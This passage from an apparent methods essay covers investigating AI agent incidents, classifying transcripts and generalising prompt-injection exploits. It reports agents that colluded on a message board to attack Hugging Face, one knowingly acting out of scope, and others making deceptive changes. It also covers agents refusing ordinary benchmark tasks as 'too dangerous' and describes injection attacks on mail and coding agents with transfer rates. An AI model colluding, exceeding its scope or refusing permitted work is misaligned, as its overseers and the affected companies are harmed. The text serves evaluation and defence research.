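These checks can't correct for how OpenAI selected the transcripts. Almost every agent in the set had found the board or shown signs of the intrusion, so the set can't show how agents without that contact behaved, which limits two of the causal claims.

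Wijk and colleagues argue that the benchmark contributed to the incident. In their account, an impossible task led an agent to look for ways to cheat, and in doing so it found the package store and the other agents there. The transcript of the agent that started the board fits this account well, since that agent asked for help only after concluding that its task was impossible. But an impossible task was evidently not enough to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 30% of them had impossible tasks, then at least 4,800 of those 6,000 agents never used it. To find out whether impossible tasks made contact more likely, someone would have to compare how common they were among the 1,200 agents that used the board and among the agents that didn't.

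The other claim is that the board spread the attack. More than 90% of the agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack, and some gave the others' participation as a reason. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". If many agents that never saw the board had also attacked Hugging Face, the board would matter less than it seems. OpenAI's search for signs of intrusion might have found some of those agents, but the larger set, which supports most of the analysis, could not have included them.

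### AI analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers checked what they could by hand.

They describe these AI analysts as often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's change to a private Hugging Face project without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive.

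GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents, and an internal OpenAI model accounted for the rest. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their analysts had lied but can't rule it out.

The errors affect some findings more than others. When an analyst traces a message to the action that sent it, a person can check the transcript. A finding that something didn't happen is much harder to check. The searches found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none that had done so. A sympathetic or careless analyst could have missed others, and nobody would know which transcripts to check for them.

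### Who controlled the investigation

OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions covered the models and their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and the benchmark's role. They did not cover whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI had said publicly that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope.

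OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They accepted the computing credits but no payment. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

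Critics say such an investigation should not be called independent. The company under investigation chose the scope, supplied the data, could veto what became public, and will decide whether the investigators may return. One critic said US transport-accident investigators have more access and editorial freedom. Others reply that OpenAI twice invited the team back and gave it more data. The record partly supports both sides. When the investigators asked for broader data in early August, OpenAI preferred to continue with the smaller set because the rest would take too long to assemble, but it supplied most of what they wanted less than two weeks later.

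The criticism is strongest about what the report leaves out. The finding that about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked another company is credible despite OpenAI's control, because OpenAI had little reason to let outsiders exaggerate its failure. But the lack of a finding about training doesn't show that training played no part, because the investigators had agreed not to examine it.

### What a root-cause investigation needs

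On 28 July, METR (2026) proposed how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's summary, they should first establish the scope and character of the misbehaviour and then its root causes. The second step includes checking whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

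| What METR says investigators need | What they had for the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Reproduction of the behaviour in similar situations | Not possible with the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts with a little over 90% of the board's activity |
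| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | Out of scope |
| For a still deeper study, retraining without parts of the data | Out of scope |

Of the items on METR's list, the investigators came closest to having the records and interviews that process tracing needs. They had much less of what reruns require. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it also prevented the most informative tests.

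One of those tests would examine why the agents were willing to help each other. A researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. That training could be a root cause, and the transcripts are consistent with it, since many agents took on work that did nothing for their own task. But the transcripts would look much the same if the agents had cooperated only because they expected the board to help them eventually. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators would have to put a version of the model without that training in the same position.

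Other tests would need only the original model and a sealed copy of its environment, without restaging the whole incident with 1,200 agents. Investigators could restore individual agents to the moment before they found the board, then give some the original board, some a board with no mention of Hugging Face, and some no board. They could also tell some agents that the scorer would check only the answer. If the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they misunderstood the scoring, the agents told this should be less likely to attack it.

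## Classifying many transcripts reliably

The red team estimated from 30 transcripts that assistant A mistook the planted message for its user's request in about 20% of its 1,000 runs. Classifying all 1,000 runs would give a more reliable estimate, but a few people can't read that many transcripts carefully. Researchers with this problem read some of the transcripts and use what they learn to write criteria that other people or AI models can apply to the rest.

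*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole procedure. Researchers decide what the analysis is for, collect the logs in a database, read some of them, and narrow their question to one they can answer from a transcript. They then build a "scanner", which is any automatic method of finding a pattern, from a keyword search to a language model. They check the scanner against human labels before using its results.

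### Writing a rubric and testing it

Reading transcripts comes before classifying them because categories chosen in advance may not fit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how its author's early list of failure types left out the ones that turned out to dominate. It also notes that nobody has tested a common recommendation to start with at least 100 transcripts. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, 100 random transcripts have a 63% chance of including it. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding transcripts that are likely to be informative, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps.

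The next step is a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows a certain behaviour. A rubric for assistant A's mistake might read:

1. If the assistant never opened the planted message, answer "no".
2. If it opened the message but neither followed the instruction nor planned to, answer "no".
3. If its reasoning attributes the instruction to the employee, answer "yes". If it attributes the instruction to the sender, answer "no".
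4. If it followed the instruction without attributing it to anyone, answer "unclear".

The team then tests the rubric on new transcripts, since a rubric adjusted until it fits 30 transcripts may fit only those 30. People label the new transcripts without seeing the scanner's answers. The team measures the scanner's errors using precision, the share of flagged transcripts that show the behaviour, and recall, the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the scanner flags.

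*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives four principles for analysing logs. Researchers should decide what the analysis has to establish, check that the logs contain everything needed to judge it, validate the labels against human ones, and compare how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. They should not claim that the behaviour caused the outcome without an experiment. The first principle determines which errors matter. A team looking for any run in which a coding agent deleted a database can check each flagged run by hand, so false alarms only take up time, but a missed deletion is serious. A team estimating how often deletions occur has to account for both kinds of error.

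### Two scores that changed their meaning

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer and must follow the company's policy. They scored each agent by the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts. First they looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially ones where the more capable agents did relatively badly. AI judges then used a rubric to decide whether the agent or the test was at fault, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had expected answers that conflicted with the written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Dropping these tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

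Those two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the dropped tasks. Broken tasks would produce scores that low, but so would very hard ones, and a search that starts from low scores will tend to find tasks whose removal raises the average. Better evidence comes from researchers at Amazon, who had checked the same benchmark separately and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks.

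Dubois and colleagues examined transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges on which a model had scored unexpectedly low. The transcripts showed agents declining steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway, so the score partly measured willingness to do the task. A keyword search for phrases such as "sorry" missed many refusals because models refuse in different words. The researchers therefore had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal.

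On 400 transcripts, the scanner's labels matched the human ones 99.0% of the time. This probably overstates its accuracy, because one researcher supplied the human labels, and the team refined the definition of indirect refusal after seeing the results, then checked it on the same transcripts. The paper also names two different models as the scanner. The test is a worked example in a guide that lists the right size for a validation set as an open question.

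### What 6,390 transcripts contained

In 2025, UK AISI published *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, a larger study of the same kind. Agents built on nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. The models came from two developers and are identified only as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

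The researchers first read failed transcripts from ten tasks and noted what stood out. They then measured features such as length and tool use across all the transcripts and searched for particular phrases. Finally, they used GPT-4.1 to look for certain statements in the agents' messages on ten solved and ten unsolved tasks.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Hard refusal | B4 used the tool for submitting answers to submit refusals |
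| Eventual soft refusal | A1, B2 and B3 tried for a while, then declared the task impossible or asked the user for help |
| Getting stuck | B1 repeated the same tool calls, and A4 kept switching between approaches |
| Poor use of the setup | B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, though they needed tools to make progress |
| Eccentricity | A1 used emotional or idiomatic language in about 30% of its messages |

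B4 did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so its score was a poor guide to its ability. B5 is a harder case. A stock refusal sentence appeared in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a warning that the request might violate its developer's usage policy. (UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a short summary, assigns the refusals and the warnings to different agents, but in the full study both figures belong to B5.)

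The effect of the 10% on B5's score depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. B5 made 710 attempts, so 10% is about 71. If it refused once on each task, it still had nine other attempts at each, and its score of 55% would hardly change. If it refused all ten attempts on seven tasks, the score could be too low by up to ten percentage points. A transcript that contains the sentence may also show the agent carrying on afterwards. The researchers don't claim to know how many more tasks the models would have solved without refusals.

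### When two readers agree

People who apply the same rubric don't always give the same answer. The simplest measure of their agreement is the share of transcripts on which they agree, but this can be high even when they disagree about nearly everything that matters. Suppose two members of the red team each read the same 100 transcripts and each flag ten:

| | Second reader flags | Second reader doesn't | Total |
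|---|---|---|---|
| First reader flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First reader doesn't | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 transcripts. But two people who each flagged ten transcripts at random would both flag a given transcript with probability 0.1 × 0.1 and both pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9, so they would agree 82% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa measures how far the readers got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

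κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If each reader had flagged 50 transcripts and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.8. The failures in the table are rare, so most of the 90% agreement comes from transcripts that neither reader flagged. Both readers flagged only five of the 15 transcripts that at least one of them flagged.

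Cemri and colleagues used kappa to develop a set of failure types in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They studied seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. Over repeated rounds, they labelled transcripts, measured agreement and refined the definitions, arriving at 14 types in three groups: poor specification of the task or system, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.88.

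That is high, but repeated refinement is meant to raise agreement, and the figure doesn't show how well newcomers would apply the types. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) merged the most common types into four categories and trained three annotators to use them. Their agreement on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.62 for the main category of each failure and 0.81 for the kind of step where the failure arose. The annotators had to pick one main category even when several applied, which may explain part of the gap.

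Clearer category definitions can raise agreement between annotators. In the pilot for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026), kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous borderline cases. After the researchers rewrote the definitions, a second person who had not seen the earlier labels agreed with them at kappas between 0.61 and 0.79. Finer categories tend to lower agreement. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the overlap between annotators' labels was 0.82 for broad classes and 0.73 for detailed ones.

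### AI models as coders

Language models make it affordable to classify thousands of transcripts. UK AISI paid about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for one statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 would have cost roughly £2,100 per statement, much less than it would cost to pay people to read them.

Models used to scan transcripts make mistakes that a careful person would rarely make. Dubois and colleagues describe some scanners that started doing the agent's task instead of grading it, and others that reported content that wasn't in the transcript. They recommend requiring the scanner to cite the passage it relies on. Models can also overlook things in the middle of a long text, and UK AISI got more reliable results by scanning one message at a time. Some models favour their own output, which is a concern when the scanner and the agent are built on the same model, as some were in the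 Hugging Face investigation.

Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 airline tasks manually and compared their results with those of two AI judges and the Amazon researchers. The kappas in the last column are based on their counts.

| Checked by | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon researchers | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 80% | 0.60 |
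| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 72% | 0.44 |

Both models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. GPT-5's 72% agreement gives the same kappa as the 90% in the red team's example, because half the airline tasks were faulty, so chance agreement was only 50%. A second model is a weak check on the first, because the two flagged 29 of the same tasks and at least six of those were sound according to the manual check.

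AI coders can miss failures too. For *MASIF* (2026), two people audited the AI-made labels on 45 transcripts of agents working together. Both accepted 64 of the 73 labels they reviewed, and no label was rejected by both. But they found 21 failures the AI had missed. Only five of the 21 were found by both, so there were probably others that neither noticed.

Agreement also depends on what the coders see. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three more AI judges the same definitions of failure, along with the agents' final responses and the correct answers. The judges could still disagree about the cause of a failure. They did not see the agents' intermediate steps, so they had little evidence for inferring a cause.

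Some critics object that using AI to check AI only moves the problem, since someone must then evaluate the checker. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task. This is plausible, but GPT-5's precision of 0.66 suggests that it isn't always easy enough. Having people read a sample of the transcripts answers the objection better, because it shows how far off the AI's count is.

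### Correcting the count

Suppose an AI coder flags 250 of assistant A's 1,000 transcripts for the mistake. The red team draws 200 of the 1,000 at random and reads them without seeing the AI's labels.

| | Person finds the mistake | Person doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| AI doesn't | 6 | 144 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The AI flagged 50 of these transcripts and the team found the mistake in 40, so the AI's rate is too high by 10/200, or five percentage points. The method in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) subtracts this difference from the rate for all the transcripts:

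25% − 5% = 20%

Another method uses the coder's error rates. It reverses the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use to show how a judge's errors distort a success rate. *AuAu* (2026), which tests language models for authoritarian leanings, applies it in this form:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The coder recognised 34 of 40 mistakes, so TPR is 0.85. It wrongly flagged 16 of the 160 other transcripts, so FPR is 0.10. The result is again (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 20%.

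The 95% interval for the corrected rate is roughly 16% to 24%. The 200 human labels alone would have given a rate of 20% with an interval of roughly 15% to 25%. The AI's 1,000 labels therefore saved the team only about 70 transcripts of additional reading, though a more accurate AI coder would save more.

The team has to sample transcripts at random or correct for how it sampled them. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating on a balanced set, with similar numbers from each class. If the team read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged transcripts, it would expect to find the mistake in 68 of the flagged ones and four of the unflagged ones, and the coder's recall would seem to be 68/72, or 94%. Scaled back to the 250 flagged and 750 unflagged transcripts, those figures become 170 and 30, which gives the correct recall of 170/200, or 85%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026)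 also warns that error rates can mislead when researchers choose a validation set for convenience, because it may contain easier or harder cases than the rest.

Rare failures are the hardest to count. Suppose the AI flags ten of the 1,000 runs because the assistant deleted a user's files, and a person confirms all ten. If she then reads a random 200 of the other 990 and finds no more deletions, there could still be as many as 13 among the 990, at 95% confidence. The true total could then be as high as 23, more than twice the confirmed number. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) had the same difficulty with police records. It used 250 human-checked passages to correct AI labels on 3,850, and the confidence intervals for the less common categories stayed wide.

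### Failures the log leaves out

A rubric cannot detect a failure that the log does not record. In UK AISI's study, GPT-4.1 found almost none of the statements it was looking for in B5's messages. But more than 75% of B5's comments were empty, and the scan did not cover its hidden reasoning, so GPT-4.1 may have had little to read. The result is also a share of messages, so one refusal among several hundred would barely change it.

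People's own reports have similar gaps. Li and colleagues compared 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 from GitHub, where developers report and fix bugs. Failures of outside tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases but 2.8% of those in papers, while planning failures made up 0.7% of the GitHub cases and 8.1% of those in papers. Li and colleagues caution that these differences may reflect what developers and researchers notice and write down. A developer sees an error message when an outside service fails, but a bad plan may not produce one.

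### Causes the rubric doesn't name

Even with a complete log, a reviewer can misclassify a failure if the rubric has no category for its cause. Li and colleagues randomly sampled 50 of their GitHub failures and judged that 39 did not fit any of Cemri and colleagues' 14 types. Those types may still be right for the groups of agents they were built for, but many of the GitHub failures involved single agents or outside software. Forcing those failures into the 14 types would produce precise but misleading counts. Dubois and colleagues recommend an "other" category with a written explanation, which at least shows how many failures don't fit.

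A rubric can miss a cause that nobody thought to look for. Researchers noticed only later that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which could have revealed to the agent that it was being tested. The evidence was in the logs, but a rubric that covered only whether the agent had complied would have missed it.

Even a rubric that names a cause may only record the order of events. Kirgis and colleagues also counted how often simulated customers persuaded an airline agent to break company policy. The count was about four times as high for GPT-4 Turbo as for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their task-completion scores were similar. The rubric attributes a violation to persuasion if the customer pressed for something the policy forbids and the agent then granted it. This would also include an agent that granted the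 request because it misread the policy on a second reading. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to rerun the same tasks with a customer who asks politely and doesn't insist.

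## From one case to a class of systems

Suppose the red team has rerun the leak on assistant A without the feature it suspects, and the leaks have stopped. The team now has a good explanation of why A sent out the file. In its report it would also like to warn that other companies' mail assistants have the same weakness, although it has attacked only A. The argument for that warning runs:

1. A planted message got assistant A to send a private file to a stranger.
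2. The attack worked because A receives its user's requests and other people's mail together, with no enforced boundary between them.
3. Other mail assistants lack this boundary too.
4. Nothing else in those assistants blocks the attack.
5. So a planted message can get them to leak private files as well.

Researchers use the same argument to generalise from any exploit to a class of systems, with some other feature F in place of the missing boundary.

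### Where the argument can fail

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | A way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit worked here | A full record, checked against what actually arrived or changed | The agent claimed to have done something it never did |
| It worked because of F | The attack stops when someone removes F and changes nothing else | The change also removed something else that the attack needed |
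| Other systems have F | Their code, their design documents or a test that detects F | They look like the first system from outside but work differently |
| Nothing in them blocks the attack | Attacks on those systems by people who adapt to each one | The model resists the message, or a filter stops a later step |

A broader description of F makes the premise about other systems easier to support but the premise about the cause harder to support. For EchoLeak, a broad description might blame the fact that Copilot reads strangers' email. Every mail assistant does that, but if some of them resist such attacks, it can't be the whole cause. A narrow description might blame the Microsoft service that forwarded the data, but few other companies' products are likely to let data out through that service. A report that leaves F vague can seem to support both premises even when no single description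 of F makes both true.

Several plausible premises can also add up to a weak argument. Suppose the team is certain that A leaked the file, and gives each of the other three premises an 80% chance of being true of assistant B, provided the earlier ones are. The chance that all three are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Assistant B could be vulnerable for some unrelated reason, so 51% is a minimum. It is still much lower than the team's confidence in any one premise.

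### What two commercial products had in common

The feature that systems share may differ from the one a single case suggests. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe their IBM team's 2025 tests of two proprietary agent products.

One was an assistant that proposes fixes for bugs reported on GitHub. It starts work when a project's owner puts a special label on a bug report, but anyone who can file a report can plant instructions in it. The assistant often treated the report as true even when the project's code contradicted it. The testers planted instructions that made it run commands on its host server, and from there they reached stored copies of other projects.

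The other product was a platform on which customers build their own agents. Here the attacker was a customer. One of the platform's features ran any code the customer supplied, without involving the language model. The testers again gained control of the container in which the code ran, and found certificates and details of internal services. Some data from earlier sessions also remained, so one customer might have been able to see another's data.

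In both products, code that an attacker could control ran with too much access and could connect freely to the outside. A reader who knew only the GitHub case would probably blame the missing boundary between instructions and data, but text planted by a stranger played no part in the second case. Eykholt and colleagues point out that many weaknesses of agents already existed in earlier computer systems. Engineers already know how to isolate untrusted code, so the weakness these two products share is easier to repair than a language model's tendency to follow instructions in planted text.

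Two products are a small sample, and Eykholt and colleagues don't explain why they reported these two. They also don't name the owners. If one company hosted both products, its setup could explain why the same weakness appeared twice.

### Is OpenClaw representative?

Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's code and design as of February 2026 to find out whether security had improved since 2025. They call OpenClaw "highly representative" of current agents, arguing that companies often take ideas from influential open-source projects or fork them (develop a separate copy of the code). If they are right, we could also learn more about other agents from the cases in *Agents of Chaos*, whose agents all ran on OpenClaw.

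They give no figures to support this. They would need to show how many of the agents in use derive from OpenClaw itself, and which parts of it those agents keep. A fork inherits a flaw in the original until someone changes that part of the code, though it may also add defences. A company that borrows only an idea may build it quite differently. Even a project with hundreds of forks is unrepresentative if most people use unrelated agents.

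The review is also a different kind of evidence from the two penetration tests. It found that OpenClaw's main session runs outside a sandbox by default, usually with all the user's privileges. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that an attacker could theoretically plant an instruction that makes the agent switch off its security features. This is a reasonable prediction from the design, but they don't report carrying out the attack. OpenClaw was also not one of the products tested in 2025, so comparing it with them can't show whether agents have improved.

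*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) has more direct evidence about an OpenClaw variant called QClaw. Of 205 attacks on QClaw, 113 (55.1%) succeeded, including 12 of the 14 attempts to get passwords and other credentials. These results establish that QClaw is vulnerable, but showing that it inherited the vulnerability would require tracing the successful attacks to code it shares with OpenClaw and checking that they also work on OpenClaw.

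### Trying the attack elsewhere

Even if another system has F, something in it may block the attack. Researchers test this by measuring transfer, the success of an attack built against one model or task when they try it on another. After their contest on concealed injections, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them once on each of 15 models. (Four models that can't read images received only 2,449.)

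| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had beaten the strongest model, Opus, usually worked on weaker models, but attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on Opus. Of all 2,679 attacks, about 67 (2.5%) succeeded against Opus. At least 22 of those were among the 44 that had originally beaten it, so at most about 45 of the other 2,635 (1.7%) succeeded.

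Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack which overcomes strong safety training exploits something more fundamental in how models follow instructions. CAISI is more cautious and mentions shared weaknesses only as a possible reason some attacks work so widely.

The high transfer rates have at least two other possible explanations. The 13 scenarios that account for Opus's failures in the final results may have been unusually easy for attackers, and attacks from easy scenarios would transfer well whatever they exploited. Comparing attacks from different models within the same 13 scenarios would test this. Participants in the contest could also reuse attacks that had worked on another model, so some of the 44 attacks may have been tried on Opus only because they had already worked on other models. That would make the high transfer rates partly circular.

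With only 44 attacks from Opus, each percentage also has a margin of error of roughly 12 to 15 percentage points either way, even if the attacks are independent. Because each attack was run only once per model, a failed attack might never work on that model or might work half the time.

At the organisers' request, suppliers had also turned off filters that normally run alongside some of the models. The results therefore show that the models themselves often failed to block transferred attacks, but a complete product might still have blocked them.

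Public examples of attacks can understate how often attacks transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. This was a sensible precaution, but anyone who studied only those 95 would conclude that attacks hardly transfer.

### Which case to generalise from

The contest's transfer rates support generalising from an exploit of the best-defended system. Someone who knew only that an attack had beaten Opus could reasonably expect it to work on another of these models about half the time or more. Knowing only that it had beaten Qwen would be a reason to expect it to work on other vulnerable models, but almost no reason to expect it to work on Opus.

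Qwen's attacks failed on Opus, but other attacks succeeded, so Opus is vulnerable to planted instructions. A case from Qwen gives little support for that conclusion, and the failure of Qwen's attacks is not evidence that Opus is safe. More generally, studying a weak system is a poor way to learn whether a strong one is vulnerable or safe.

"Strongest" also refers to an average, so an individual attack may not follow the ranking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same general asymmetry in an earlier contest, but it also describes one injection that attackers can adapt to a new goal by changing only the harmful request.

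| Model | Share of behaviours on which the injection worked |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% |
| Command-R | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% |

Llama 3.3 70B was among the models most vulnerable to transferred attacks in general, yet this injection worked on it less often than on any of the three Gemini models. The injection may exploit something in how Google trained those models. Zou and colleagues also found that models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tend to have similar vulnerabilities. Success on three models from different developers is therefore better evidence for a broad claim than success on three models from the same developer.

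The table also shows the risk of choosing a single task. Even on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the injection failed on 42% of behaviours. A case study could have reported a failure or a success, and neither would have shown how often the injection works across behaviours.

### When the attack doesn't work elsewhere

If a planted message fails on assistant B, B may lack the weakness, or the message may not suit B. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that attacks tuned with access to the internals of open models did not transfer to frontier models. That result alone is weak evidence that the frontier models would resist other kinds of attack.

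A more flexible attacker can sometimes show whether other systems share a weakness. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach language models to write injections for tasks on a software-development platform. The trained attackers also succeeded on shopping and everyday tasks, including against models not used in training. They still succeeded on AgentDojo against two versions of GPT-5.6, while a fixed attack and an untrained attacker failed. Using only the fixed attack, the researchers might have concluded that the two models had no such weakness.

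But a trained attacker's success doesn't show which weakness the attacker used, so it is evidence that other systems are vulnerable but not evidence for any particular explanation of why.

### Keeping the reason along with the attack

*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tries to make transfer tests more informative by recording why each attack is supposed to work. Each weakness has a "vulnerability concept", which includes the explanation, the condition that makes the attack possible, an example and an observation that would refute the explanation. In one concept, the explanation is that the agent accepts a person's claim to own something without proof. The attack is possible if the agent can take a privileged action without separate authorisation, and the explanation is refuted if the agent checks who the owner is.

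A group of AI agents does the research. One writes down the explanation and the refuting observation before another designs the attack, so they can't adjust the explanation to fit a success. A third reads the transcript and decides whether it confirms the explanation, refutes it or leaves the matter open. A concept qualifies for reuse only if it has at least three confirmations, at least one of them in a successful attack, and if

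(confirmations + 1) / (confirmations + refutations + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations and one refutation give 4/6, or 0.67, which is enough. Three confirmations and two refutations give 4/7, or 0.57, which isn't.

Mao and colleagues targeted Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. They ran each agent on three models from other companies and three sets of tasks, making 18 settings in total. They found 117 concepts, which they sorted into eight families. Explanations based on claimed authorisation appeared in 15 settings, but explanations in which the attacker presents a harmful request as fiction appeared in only two. The claimed authorisation family is therefore a good candidate for a systemic weakness, while the fiction family seems to depend heavily on the setting.

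They then used the stored concepts to write one new attack per task, with no retries, and changed one part of the setting at a time.

| What changed | Success with reused concepts | Success with concepts found in the target setting |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 88% of the target setting's own rate, on average | 100% by definition |
| The surrounding software | 39.3% | 47.0% |
| The tasks, from DTap to AgentHazard | 53.7% | 75% to 77% |
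| The tasks, from DTap to AgentDyn | 7.7% | 20% to 25% |

AgentHazard, AgentDyn and DTap are the three sets of tasks. The averages hide some large differences between models. Concepts found on a DeepSeek model worked better on a MiniMax model than MiniMax's own concepts (86.7% against 75.6%). On a Kimi model, MiniMax's concepts reached only 43.3%, compared with 71.1% for Kimi's own.

Mao and colleagues attribute the 7.7% to concepts that rely on a system behind the agent that stores records the agent can change. If they are right, AgentDyn lacked the enabling condition, so the premise that other systems have F was false there. But they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and a test that added the missing condition to AgentDyn would be more convincing.

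Their experiment on defences comes closest to removing F. For each family, they wrote a patch that targets its enabling condition, for example by checking authorisation before a privileged action. With all the patches in place, the attack success rate on AgentHazard fell from 77.4% to 36.7% for Claude Code and from 74.8% to 33.3% for Codex. The patches did better than the general-purpose filters they tried. But a check before every privileged action could also stop attacks that work for a different reason, so the fall doesn't prove the explanations are right. Trying each patch on the other families' attacks would show how specific it is. More than a third of attacks still succeeded against the patched Claude Code, so either the patches left the conditions partly in place or some attacks didn't need them.

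The evidence that stored explanations are more useful than stored attacks is mixed. Attacks based on the concepts succeeded 47.0% of the time overall, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method, but Mao and colleagues' research agents ran on stronger models than the rivals did. When both methods used the same model to attack DeepSeek, theirs tied on AgentHazard and led by about 11 percentage points on AgentDyn and one point on DTap. Replaying the benchmarks' published attacks would have averaged about 37%, more than any of the rivals. A comparison within their own method is more persuasive. When they dropped the requirement to state a refuting observation in advance, success on new tasks fell by an average of 13.4 points.

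The targets also differed from the products most people use. Neither coding agent ran on its own company's models, and Claude Code ran without its usual user-approval prompts. The results are therefore weak evidence that these attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

### Collections of incidents

Another way to move beyond one case is to collect many. In medicine, a case series describes several patients with the same condition, without a comparison group. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a case series of 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR gathered them for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. As in the Hugging Face attack, the concern is what agents do when no attacker is misdirecting them.

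| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of what models can do | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on three models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

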